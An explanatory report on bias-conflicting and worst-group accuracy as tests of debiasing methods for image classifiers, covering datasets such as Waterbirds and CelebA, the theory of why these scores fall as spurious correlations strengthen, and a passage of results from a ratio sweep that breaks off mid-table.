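# Bias-Conflicting Accuracy as a Test of Debiasing, and How It Misleads When Bias Strength Varies

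## Shortcuts, groups and the scores used to detect them

Machine learning researchers use bias-conflicting accuracy to test whether a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs such as photographs, relies on a misleading cue. It is the share of correct predictions on test examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Researchers report it mainly when they propose debiasing methods, which are changes to training meant to make a classifier rely less on such cues. Worst-group accuracy is a closely related measure with the same purpose.

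In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list several names for the problem, including shortcuts, dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias. A classifier that relies on a spurious cue can do well on data that resemble its training set but fail once the cue no longer accompanies the label. Ye and colleagues give the example of pneumonia detectors that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

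### The waterbird example

Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the photographs it is trained on, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A rule based on the background alone fits these photographs almost as well as a rule based on the bird's body. The classifier has learned a shortcut if its predictions depend on the background.

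The bird's body is the core feature, the one that defines the class. The background is a spurious attribute, which correlates with the label in training but does not define the class. A sample is bias-aligned if its background fits this correlation, like a gull over the sea, and bias-conflicting if it does not, like a gull in a bamboo forest. All examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute form a group, so the bird task has four groups, two aligned and two conflicting. The conflicting ratio is the share of conflicting samples in the training set, here 5%. It is the usual measure of bias strength, which is how closely the spurious attribute tracks the label in training, and a low ratio means a strong bias.

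Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs from one collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

A correlation in the training data does not always produce a shortcut. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images had the colour paired with their digit. They then trained a classifier with vanilla training, which minimises average loss with no debiasing step (also called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). On test images without the correlation, this classifier recognised 50.34% of the digits, compared with 96.41% for one trained on images without the correlation. But when the task was to recognise the colour, with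 the digit as the misleading attribute, accuracy stayed at 99.97%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a correlated attribute does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature.

### Why average accuracy misses the shortcut

Ordinary test data resemble the training data, so most of them are aligned. The table below gives invented results for a bird classifier on 4,000 test images, 95% of them aligned.

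| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,881 of 1,900 correct (99%) | 30 of 100 correct (30%) |
| Landbird | 50 of 100 correct (50%) | 1,881 of 1,900 correct (99%) |

The classifier gets 99% of the aligned images right and 40% of the conflicting ones (80 of 200). Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 96%. This is only about one percentage point better than a rule that ignored the bird and reported only the background, which would score 95% on the same images.

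Several scores reveal the failure. In their definitions, $A_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$ and $n_g$ is the number of test samples in that group. $C$ is the set of conflicting groups, $M$ is the set of the $m$ groups that are rare in training, and $G$ is the set of all $k$ groups.

| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting accuracy | $\sum_{g \in C} n_g A_g \,/\, \sum_{g \in C} n_g$ | 40% |
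| Worst-group accuracy | $\min_{g \in G} A_g$ | 30% |
| Minority-group accuracy | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g \in M} A_g$ | 40% |
| Unbiased accuracy | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in G} A_g$ | 69.5% |

Worst-group accuracy can never exceed the other three scores, since a minimum over all groups is at most an average over some of them. It equals conflicting accuracy only if all conflicting groups have the same accuracy and no aligned group has a lower one. Because it also covers the aligned groups, it can fall when a debiasing method overcorrects at their expense. Sagawa and colleagues tried an adjustment that gives extra emphasis to small groups during training. At a high setting, it raised accuracy for waterbirds on land but lowered it for landbirds on land. Conflicting accuracy would reflect only the gain, because landbirds on land are an aligned group.

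Taking the minimum accuracy across groups also avoids having to decide which groups are aligned. Sagawa and colleagues also studied a language task with three labels (the first sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the second) and two attribute values (the second sentence contains a negation word or doesn't). Negation is correlated with contradiction in the training data. It is unclear whether neutral pairs without negation should count as aligned or conflicting, but their accuracy can be included in the minimum either way.

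Minority-group accuracy and conflicting accuracy are the same in the bird example, and some authors treat the terms as equivalent. They differ when a conflicting group is large. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the usual task is to predict whether hair is blond or dark, with gender as the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Dark-haired women also contradict the pattern that pairs blond hair with women and dark hair with men, but they are numerous. Minority-group accuracy therefore covers only the blond men, while conflicting accuracy also includes the dark-haired women.

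### The inference behind the test

On a conflicting sample, the spurious attribute points to the wrong class, so a classifier that follows the attribute will misclassify it. A classifier that uses only the core feature should do about equally well on aligned and conflicting samples, other things being equal. Researchers therefore read a large accuracy gap between the two groups as a sign of reliance on the shortcut, and a smaller gap after debiasing as a sign that the reliance has weakened.

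The present form of the test owes most to two papers. Sagawa and colleagues defined groups by label and spurious attribute, and expected a model that had learned the correlation between them to do poorly in groups where the correlation doesn't hold. As expected, models given standard training had an average test accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group, and 94.8% on CelebA but 41.1% in the worst group. The gap has to be measured on test images, because the same models reached at least 99.9% on the training images even in their worst group. A large neural network can memorise a few dozen exceptions without learning what they have in common with the rest of their class.

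Nam and colleagues introduced the terms "aligned" and "conflicting". A sample is aligned if a decision rule based on the spurious attribute classifies it correctly, and conflicting if the rule misclassifies it. They built one evaluation set with equal numbers of every label–attribute pair, then made a second by removing the aligned samples from the first. They also deliberately trained a biased model, which reached 100% accuracy on aligned coloured digits but performed close to random guessing on conflicting ones. They inferred that it used the colour and had not learned the digits.

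There is little reason to doubt the inference for a model that one-sided. Most classifiers fall between the extremes, and a middling score is harder to interpret for them. A model can also make errors on conflicting samples because it learned the core feature poorly, for instance when the training set had too few conflicting samples.

### Two families of debiasing method

The methods that researchers compare with these scores differ mainly in what information they need about the training data. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied, needs a group label for every training sample. Vanilla training minimises the average loss over all samples, whereas group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest average loss.

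Such labels are costly, and for an unsuspected shortcut nobody would have collected them. A second family of methods does without them in training and relies on a biased auxiliary model, which is a model trained to depend on the shortcut so that its errors can indicate which samples conflict. Three members of this family recur in the literature:

- LfF (Learning from Failure), the method of Nam and colleagues, trains a biased and a debiased network side by side. Each sample gets the weight $L_B/(L_B+L_D)$ in the training of the debiased network, where $L_B$ and $L_D$ are the losses of the biased and the debiased network on it. A sample that only the biased network finds hard receives a weight close to one.
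- DisEnt keeps this weighting and adds artificial conflicting samples. It learns separate internal representations of the core feature and the spurious attribute, then swaps them between images.
- JTT (Just Train Twice) stops a first round of vanilla training early, collects the samples that the model misclassifies, and gives them more weight in a second round. As Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, point out, it still needs group labels for its validation data, on which researchers choose its settings.

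All three depend on the biased model's errors being mostly conflicting samples. Garg and colleagues work out how far this holds in an idealised two-class case. Let the attribute match the label in a share $\rho$ of samples, and let the model's prediction follow the attribute except with probability $\epsilon$. The share of conflicting samples among the errors is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

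With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$ this comes to about 72%, although conflicting samples make up only 5% of the data. A first model that follows the attribute is therefore a useful but imperfect detector. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) caution in *Out of Spuriousity* that nothing guarantees the model will follow the attribute, and that a model which fits its training set perfectly leaves no errors to collect. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* that even a small number of conflicting samples in the training set keeps the auxiliary model in LfF and DisEnt from becoming fully biased, which makes the weights worse.

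### What "unbiased accuracy" measures on each dataset

Most of the evidence discussed in this report comes from six image datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, which have already appeared. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and each digit mostly appears in its own colour during training. Corrupted CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, and most pictures of each kind have the same type of image corruption, such as snow, fog or pixelation. In BFFHQ (biased Flickr-Faces-HQ), the task is to classify faces as young or old, and nearly all the young faces in the training set are women's and nearly all the old ones are men's. In BAR (biased action recognition), the task is to identify which of six actions a photograph shows, and each action is tied to a typical place, such as a rock wall for climbing.

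Unbiased accuracy is supposed to come from test data in which label and spurious attribute are uncorrelated. In a task with $K$ classes and $K$ attribute values there are $K^2$ groups, of which $K$ are aligned. If all groups have equal weight, conflicting samples make up a share $(K-1)/K$ of the test, and

$$A_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{1}{K}\,A_{\text{aligned}} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,A_{\text{conflicting}}.$$

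The same name therefore stands for quite different mixtures.

| Dataset | Classes | Common test | Weight of conflicting samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10 | equal numbers of every digit–colour pair | about 90% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 10 | equal numbers of every object–corruption pair | about 90% |
| Waterbirds | 2 | each kind of bird split equally between backgrounds | 50% |
| CelebA | 2 | official split, with accuracy averaged over the four groups | 50% |
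| BFFHQ | 2 | balanced, or with aligned samples removed | 50% or 100% |
| BAR | 6 | only images outside the typical action–place pairs | close to 100% |

The published figures fit the formula closely. For vanilla training on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting samples, Nam and colleagues report 44.83% conflicting accuracy and 50.34% unbiased accuracy. If the classifier gets every aligned digit right, the formula gives 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.83%, or 50.35%. In a ten-class task, then, unbiased accuracy is only a few points higher than conflicting accuracy. In a two-class task, aligned samples make up half of the unbiased score, so a classifier that relied entirely on the shortcut would still score 50%.

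This weighting can change which method comes out ahead. Nam and colleagues also used CelebA to predict heavy make-up, with gender again as the spurious attribute:

| Method | Unbiased accuracy | Conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla training | 62.00% | 33.75% |
| LfF | 66.20% | 45.48% |
| Group DRO | 64.88% | 50.24% |

LfF leads on unbiased accuracy and group DRO on conflicting accuracy. Weighting the four groups equally implies aligned accuracies of about 87% for LfF and 80% for group DRO, so group DRO's higher accuracy on conflicting samples comes with lower accuracy on aligned ones. LfF leads on unbiased accuracy by only 1.3 points, about as much as its own results varied between runs, so that ranking is weak evidence.

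Some versions of the BFFHQ test set leave out the aligned half, which makes unbiased and conflicting accuracy the same number. Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024), in *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, used the balanced version, with 0.5% conflicting samples in training. Vanilla training scored 79.77% on average and 60.13% on the conflicting half. At the same ratio, Lee and colleagues report 55.64% for vanilla training on what they label an unbiased test set. This is close to the conflicting score of Pastore and colleagues and 24 points below their average, which suggests that the test set used by Lee and colleagues had no aligned samples. The comparison is not conclusive, because Lee and colleagues trained their network from random initial weights and Pastore and colleagues started from a pretrained one.

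BAR's images have no labels for the spurious attribute, so Pastore and colleagues report only average accuracy on it. But crowd workers had sorted the images so that the 654 test photographs show the actions away from their typical places, and Nam and colleagues regard the test set as similar to a bias-conflicting one. Average accuracy on BAR is therefore approximately a bias-conflicting accuracy.

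Average accuracy on Waterbirds is also calculated in two ways. Half of the test images conflict, but Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, where only 5% of images conflict. Pastore and colleagues take the plain average over the balanced test set. Pooling the two conflicting groups also affects conflicting accuracy. The 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds in the training set, so roughly 1,100 of its 4,795 birds are waterbirds. If the test set has a similar mix of waterbirds and landbirds, landbirds on water count about three times as much as waterbirds on land in a pooled conflicting score.

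Recent papers still use these scores as their main evidence. In June 2026, Garg and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy on four of their five benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA. In a 2025 computer vision conference paper, Pastore and colleagues ranked methods on Waterbirds and BFFHQ by conflicting accuracy, but their Waterbirds column mixes the two scores. It lists 84.31% for vanilla training, which they measured over all conflicting images, and 91.40% for group DRO, which matches the worst-group accuracy published by Sagawa and colleagues. The column therefore shows group DRO 7 points ahead of vanilla training. In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, which uses worst-group accuracy for both methods, vanilla training scored 63.7% and group DRO was almost 28 points ahead.

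## Why conflicting accuracy falls as conflicting samples become rarer

A classifier's conflicting accuracy depends on its training data as well as its training method, and it usually falls as conflicting samples become rarer. Part of this fall would occur even for an ideal classifier, one that makes the best possible predictions for the distribution its training data come from.

### The ideal classifier on biased data

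Suppose a task has two equally likely labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The core feature is a number $x$ that follows a normal distribution with mean $y \cdot m$ and standard deviation $s$. The spurious attribute $a$ is plainly visible and equals $y$ with probability $r$ and $-y$ otherwise, so the conflicting ratio is $1-r$. Given the label, $x$ and $a$ are independent. In the bird task, $x$ could be a score for how much the bird's body looks like a waterbird's, and $a$ would be the background.

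The ideal classifier works out how likely each label is, given $x$ and $a$, and picks the likelier one. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds is a sum with one term for each piece of evidence:

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid x,a)}{P(y=-1\mid x,a)} = \frac{2m}{s^2}\,x + a\,L, \qquad L=\log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The term in $x$ comes from the ratio of the two normal densities, and $aL$ comes from the attribute, since a label that agrees with it is $r/(1-r)$ times as likely as one that doesn't.

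The classifier predicts $+1$ when the sum is positive. For a conflicting sample with $y=+1$, the attribute is $-1$, so $x$ has to exceed $Ls^2/(2m)$ instead of zero. For an aligned sample the threshold moves by the same amount in the other direction. Let $d=m/s$, which measures how well the core feature separates the two classes, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Then

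$$A_{\text{conflicting}} = \Phi\!\left(d-\frac{L}{2d}\right), \qquad A_{\text{aligned}} = \Phi\!\left(d+\frac{L}{2d}\right).$$

With $d=1.5$, the core feature alone would give 93.3% accuracy, and the ideal classifier scores as follows.

| $r$ | Conflicting ratio | Conflicting accuracy | Aligned accuracy | Average on data like the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
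| 0.8 | 20% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 69.8% | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.7% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 39.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

At $r=0.99$, the threshold for conflicting samples lies just beyond the average core feature of their class. The classifier therefore gives a waterbird with a typical body on land a slightly higher probability of being a landbird than a waterbird.

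The weight on the core feature is $2m/s^2$ in every row, and only $L$ changes. Without the term $aL$, the classifier would decide by the sign of $x$ and score 93.3% in every group at every $r$. Conflicting accuracy falls by about half between $r=0.5$ and $r=0.99$, although the classifier has learned the core feature equally well in both cases. The fall reflects a heavier weight on the attribute, so it would be a mistake to conclude from accuracies of 85% and 49% that one model had learned the birds' bodies better than the other.

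At $r=0.99$, dropping $aL$ raises conflicting accuracy by almost 45 points but lowers average accuracy on data like the training set from 99.4% to 93.3%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve performance as long as the test data follow the training distribution.

### The same term in published theory

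The example is only an illustration, with one core number, normally distributed noise and unlimited data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, derive a more general version of the correction. They look for the classifier with the highest group-balanced accuracy, their name for unbiased accuracy with all groups weighted equally, and allow any number of labels and attribute values. If every image has one definite attribute value $a$, the best prediction is the label $y$ that maximises

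$$f_y(x) - \ln P(y,a).$$

Here $x$ is the whole image, $P(y,a)$ is the group's share of the training data, and $f_y(x)$ is the logit, the score a network assigns to label $y$ before converting its scores to probabilities. The result assumes the logits reproduce the true label probabilities. In the two-label example, the groups with $a=+1$ have shares $r/2$ and $(1-r)/2$. Subtracting the logarithms of these shares lowers the log-odds by $\log(r/(1-r))$, so the correction removes exactly $aL$.

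Liu and colleagues apply the correction during training by adding $\ln P(y,a)$ to the logits inside the loss, so the network itself no longer has to reproduce the group frequencies. To reach the same loss on a conflicting sample, the network must now raise the correct label's logit further above the wrong one's, by an extra $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, at $r=0.99$. Their method has no attribute labels, so it estimates $a$ and the group shares from the predictions of a biased auxiliary model, and errors in those predictions carry over into the correction. If every training sample is aligned, $L$ is infinite and, as Liu and colleagues note, nothing can separate the attribute from the core feature.

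*On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024) comes closest to the derivation above. It studies the best linear classifier in a model where the spurious feature is also noisy. Apart from an overall scale, the classifier's weights on the core feature are the same at every correlation ratio. Its weights on the spurious feature grow with the ratio, as long as that feature is not much easier to separate than the core feature. If it is much easier to separate and the ratio is close to 1, several classifiers can be equally good on the training distribution, some relying on the core feature and others on the spurious one.

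They also prove a limit on how fast test accuracy can change with $r$. This limit contains the factor $1/(r(1-r))$, which is the derivative of $L$ and grows without bound as $r$ approaches 1. The table above shows the same pattern, with conflicting accuracy falling by 8 points between $r=0.5$ and $r=0.8$ but by 21 points between $r=0.95$ and $r=0.99$.

The score depends on how separable the two features are, as well as on the ratio. With $r=0.999$ in training and no correlation in the test data, accuracy in Wang and Wang's synthetic examples ranges from 52.8% to 97.0% as separability varies. A rule based only on the core feature would score about 92% in the lowest-scoring case and 99% in the highest-scoring one.

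Wang and Wang tested their curve on real images, including a version of Waterbirds. They measured a model's test accuracy at $r=0.9$ and $r=0.999$, inferred the two separability values from these results, and predicted the accuracy at other ratios. The predictions were close to the average of ten runs, for deep networks as well as linear models. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence that the networks behave like the ideal classifier, because a smooth curve fitted at two points could also match a decline with other causes.

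Measurements inside trained networks partly support this explanation. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, trained small networks on coloured digits and estimated how much information the last hidden layer carried about the digit and about the colour. Worst-group accuracy dropped substantially when the layer carried a lot of information about colour, even if it also carried a lot about the digit. So real networks can also score low despite having learned the core feature well. However, the layer also carried less information about the digit as the correlation between digit and colour became stronger, which does not happen in the ideal classifier.

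### When the core feature settles the label

The ideal classifier uses the attribute only because $x$ is sometimes ambiguous. As $d$ grows, $L/(2d)$ shrinks and the accuracy lost on conflicting samples goes to zero. At $r=0.99$, the ideal classifier gets about 91% of conflicting samples right if the core feature alone gives 99% accuracy, and about 99% if the core feature alone gives 99.9%. If the core feature fully determines the label, the attribute adds no information, and the ideal classifier loses no accuracy on conflicting samples at any $r$ below 1.

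*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) gives a general form of this result. When a stable feature determines the label, the best predictor for the training distribution is also the best for any test distribution in which the shortcut relates to the label differently. Vanilla training optimizes for this predictor, yet the resulting models still rely on the shortcut.

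Many benchmark tasks are close to this case. The shape of a handwritten digit nearly always shows which digit it is, but on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting samples, vanilla training got more than half of the conflicting digits wrong. Ambiguous images can hardly explain so many errors, so most of the drop must come from how networks learn from a limited training set. The derivation may still apply loosely, because a network that has only partly learned the digits has a noisy estimate of the core feature. Colour is then useful evidence for the network, even though a person would not need it.

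Researchers have proposed several more specific causes. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, point out that studies usually examine only one or a few of these causes, although in practice they may occur together.

### Memorising the exceptions

A model is overparameterised if it is much larger than needed to fit every training sample. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) followed up the study that introduced Waterbirds by asking why such models do badly on small groups even when training gives those groups extra weight (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*). They weighted each sample by the inverse of its group's share, so all groups counted equally. In the derivation above, this is equivalent to setting $r=0.5$, which removes $aL$.

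The weighting worked fairly well for small models. On CelebA, the narrowest network reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy. Wider networks had better average accuracy, but those large enough to fit every training sample had worst-group accuracy below 40%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many samples a model has to memorise. A model that follows the attribute fits the aligned samples easily but has to memorise the conflicting ones, while a model that follows the core feature has to memorise any sample, aligned or conflicting, whose core feature is misleading. If training favours less memorisation, a model will follow the attribute when conflicting samples are few.

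Sagawa and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 3,000 training samples, an almost noise-free attribute and a core feature that would classify only about 84% of samples correctly on its own. With 10% conflicting samples, using only the attribute would misclassify 300 samples, while using only the core feature would misclassify roughly 480. Large models reached about 45% worst-group accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the best small model. With 50% conflicting samples, using only the attribute would misclassify 1,500, and large models did better than all the small ones. Larger models also stopped lowering worst-group accuracy when the researchers replaced the attribute's signal with noise.

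For a proof, they used a linear model with a large number of extra inputs that contain only random noise. With enough of these inputs, the noise vectors of different samples are almost perpendicular. A weight along one sample's noise vector then changes the prediction for that sample and hardly affects any other, which amounts to memorising it. Each memorised sample adds a similar amount to the squared length of the weight vector. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends towards the shortest weight vector that classifies every training sample correctly with a fixed margin. For $n$ training samples, of which $n_{\min}$ are conflicting, Sagawa and colleagues show that

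$$\|w_{\text{attribute}}\|^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,\frac{n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge c_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2},$$

where $w_{\text{attribute}}$ is a solution that ignores the core feature, $w_{\text{core}}$ is any solution that ignores the attribute, $\sigma^2$ measures the size of the noise vectors, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. When $n_{\min}$ is a small enough part of $n$, the solution based on the attribute is shorter. Giving conflicting samples more weight in the loss makes no difference, because it does not change which solution is shortest.

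The full theorem applies only to conflicting ratios of up to about 0.05%, a tenth of the lowest ratio in the table above. It shows that the mechanism can occur but does not predict benchmark scores. Another experiment by Sagawa and colleagues gives better evidence that the mechanism matters in practice. Under the weighted loss, strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, kept big models from fitting every sample and raised their worst-group accuracy.

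Memorisation doesn't explain why vanilla models did badly in the worst group at every size, including sizes too small to memorise the exceptions. A likely reason is that a few conflicting samples add little to the average loss, so even a small model lowers its loss by following the attribute. The theorem also assumes that the core feature is noisy. If it were perfectly clean, a model that followed it would have no exceptions to memorise, and the argument for the shortcut would no longer hold.

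### Geometric skew

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for causes of failure that remain when the core feature is clean. In the tasks they studied, the core feature determines the label, the attribute has two values, and the core feature and the attribute are independent given the label.

In the simplest task, the core feature is equal to $y$ and the attribute is $+1$ or $-1$, so all samples lie on the four corners of a square. The maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training samples. On the square, it uses only the core feature, however rare the conflicting samples are. But when the core feature consists of handwritten digits, the same kind of classifier does rely on the attribute, and its accuracy on test data with the attribute reversed falls as the correlation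 between attribute and label in the training data grows.

Real digits vary within each class. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the more digits a classifier has to separate with a fixed margin, the longer its weight vector has to be. They do not prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the length needed to separate all training samples by the core feature alone, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the length needed to separate only the conflicting ones. If conflicting samples are few, $\|w_{\min}\|$ is much smaller than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. They call this gap the geometric skew.

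A classifier can take advantage of the gap by using the attribute to separate the aligned samples and a short core vector to separate the conflicting ones. In total this takes less length than separating everything by the core feature, so it gives a larger margin. For an attribute with values $+1$ and $-1$, a simplified form of their theorem places the attribute's weight $w_a$ between two limits:

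$$1-2\sqrt{\kappa}\;\le\; w_a \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa}-1, \qquad \kappa=\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}.$$

Reversing the attribute of an aligned sample lowers its score by $2w_a$. The samples closest to the boundary have a score of 1, so the classifier misclassifies them after the reversal if $w_a$ is greater than one half. The lower limit on $w_a$ guarantees this when $\kappa$ is below 1/16. As conflicting samples become more common, $\kappa$ moves towards 1 and the upper limit forces $w_a$ towards zero. The limits are loose for intermediate values of $\kappa$, and at $\kappa=0.25$ they allow any weight from 0 to 3.

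As in the memorisation argument, the shortcut leaves only a small set of samples to deal with by other means. But for geometric skew, it is enough that some samples are harder to separate than others, even if the core feature is not misleading.

### Statistical skew

The four corners of the square have no geometric skew, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier trained on them for a limited time still puts weight on the attribute. At the start of training, every sample has about the same loss, so the first update changes each feature's weight in proportion to its average correlation with the label. This average is 1 for the core feature and $2r-1$ for the attribute. At $r=0.99$, the attribute's average is 0.98, so both features gain almost the same weight. Later updates correct this only slowly, because the gradients shrink along with the loss.

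A short calculation shows where the attribute's weight ends up. Let $w_c$ be the weight on the core feature. The exponential loss, which Nagarajan and colleagues use in their analysis, has the average

$$e^{-w_c}\left[\,r\,e^{-w_a}+(1-r)\,e^{w_a}\right].$$

For any value of $w_c$, this is smallest at $w_a=L/2$, with the same $L$ as in the ideal classifier. During training, $w_a$ settles near this value, while $w_c$ keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of the training time $t$. The attribute's influence relative to the core feature therefore shrinks in proportion to $L/\ln t$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for all tasks in their class if the data have no geometric skew. They call the resulting reliance on the attribute statistical skew.

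The attribute's relative influence declines very slowly during training. Increasing training time from a thousand units to a million only halves it. After the same amount of training, the influence is about 1.6 times as large at $r=0.99$ as at $r=0.95$.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that networks in a synthetic setting learn core features more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger or the spurious feature is simpler. If networks are trained for the same length of time, those trained with a lower conflicting ratio may therefore learn the core feature less fully, as well as put more weight on the attribute. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that information about the digit declined as the correlation grew.

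### The ratio and the number of conflicting samples

In most experiments, the conflicting ratio and the number of conflicting samples change together. Waterbirds has about 240 conflicting training images at a ratio of 5%, and a version of the same size with a ratio of 1% would have 48. If conflicting accuracy fell, the cause could be the stronger correlation or the smaller number of birds on unusual backgrounds. The simulation by Sagawa and colleagues has the same limitation because they kept the total at 3,000 samples. Other changes to a training set separate the two quantities.

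| Change to the training set | Conflicting ratio | Number of distinct conflicting samples |
|---|---|---|
| Replace conflicting samples with aligned ones | falls | falls |
| Add copies of aligned samples | falls | stays the same |
| Remove aligned samples | rises | stays the same |
| Add new samples of both kinds in proportion | stays the same | rises |

Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect of copying aligned samples. They made two versions of each image in a set, one with an aligned attribute and one with a conflicting attribute. They then copied aligned images until these outnumbered the conflicting ones by 10 to 1. Exact copies don't affect which samples are hardest to separate, so the enlarged set had statistical skew but no geometric skew. For both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, networks relied more on the attribute when trained on the enlarged set than when trained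 on the balanced set. The ratio therefore affects how much networks rely on the attribute, even when the distinct conflicting images stay the same.

Sagawa and colleagues removed samples at random from the larger groups until every group was as small as the smallest. On CelebA this left 3.4% of the training images, including all the blond men. A large network given vanilla training on this remainder reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with less than 50% for vanilla training on the full set. No group had gained any images, so the improvement must have come from the balance between groups. Longer training is an unlikely explanation because, although the network made ten times as many passes over the reduced set, it processed only about a third as many images in total. Average accuracy was lower, at 88.9% compared with 95.4% for the best vanilla model on the full set.

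The effect of changing the number of conflicting samples while keeping the ratio fixed is less clear. The ideal classifier and the calculation for statistical skew depend only on $r$. In the bounds on memorisation, $n_{\min}$ and $n$ grow in proportion if the ratio is fixed, so a larger dataset does little to change which solution is shorter. Geometric skew depends on how quickly the required length grows with the number of samples. If this growth levels off in large datasets, $\kappa$ will be closer to 1 and reliance on the attribute should weaken, even at the same ratio.

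The number of conflicting samples also affects generalisation, since a network can memorise a handful of them. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between a class's worst-group loss and its average loss. One part of the limit depends on how far apart the network's internal representations are for samples of the same class with different attributes. Another part is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training samples in the smallest group, whatever its share of the dataset, so having 100 times as many samples in that group makes this part ten times smaller.

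Correcting the logits changes how much the conflicting samples influence training but does not add more of them. Liu and colleagues therefore combine this correction with Group MixUp, which blends existing samples to create new examples for the small groups.

A larger dataset can give lower accuracy on conflicting samples even when it contains the same number of them, because its conflicting ratio is lower. Suppose one training set has 1,000 samples and another has 10,000, and each contains 50 conflicting samples. Their conflicting ratios are 5% and 0.5%. At these ratios, the ideal classifier in the example above scores about 70% and 40% on conflicting samples.

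## What experiments find when the conflicting ratio is changed

The theory explains why conflicting accuracy falls as conflicting samples become rarer, but it does not predict whether a debiasing method keeps its lead over vanilla training when the ratio changes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, tested this with nine methods on four datasets, at ratios from 0.5% to 20%. (This is not the study of auxiliary models by Lee, Park and colleagues, although the two teams overlap.) On Colored MNIST, LfF scored 32 points higher than vanilla training at the lowest ratio and 2 points lower at the highest.

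### Design of the sweep

Apart from vanilla training, the methods fall into three groups according to what they need to know about the shortcut:

- LNL and EnD need an attribute label for every training sample.
- HEX, ReBias and SoftCon work without such labels, but the researcher has to specify in advance what kind of shortcut to expect, such as colour or texture.
- LfF, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble need neither. BiasEnsemble is an addition to methods like LfF that removes likely conflicting samples from the auxiliary model's training data.

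The researchers built versions of Colored MNIST, BFFHQ and Waterbirds with 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20% conflicting samples. They kept the size of each training set almost constant by replacing aligned images with conflicting ones as the ratio rose. Between the lowest and highest ratios, the number of conflicting images rose from 90 to 3,600 in BFFHQ and from 24 to 959 in Waterbirds. For BAR, they kept 1,493 aligned photographs and added 13, 76 or 370 conflicting ones, for ratios of about 1%, 5% and 20%. The ratio and the number of conflicting samples rise together on all four datasets, so either could be the cause of a change in ranking.

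On Colored MNIST, all methods used the same small fully connected network. On the other datasets, they all used ResNet-18, a standard image network of moderate size. Only the BAR network started from pretrained weights. Each score is the mean of five runs. For every dataset and ratio, the researchers chose the settings and stopping points that gave the highest harmonic mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy on validation data.

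### Where the order reverses

The table gives conflicting accuracy in per cent. Its last column shows the best result among the five methods that need attribute labels or advance knowledge of the shortcut.

| Dataset | Ratio | Vanilla | LfF | DisEnt | BiasEnsemble | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 27.0 | 59.1 | 58.0 | 64.3 | 29.4 (EnD) |
| | 1% | 44.1 | 74.9 | 72.1 | 76.5 | 53.1 (EnD) |
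| | 2% | 63.1 | 81.6 | 75.0 | 82.2 | 67.5 (EnD) |
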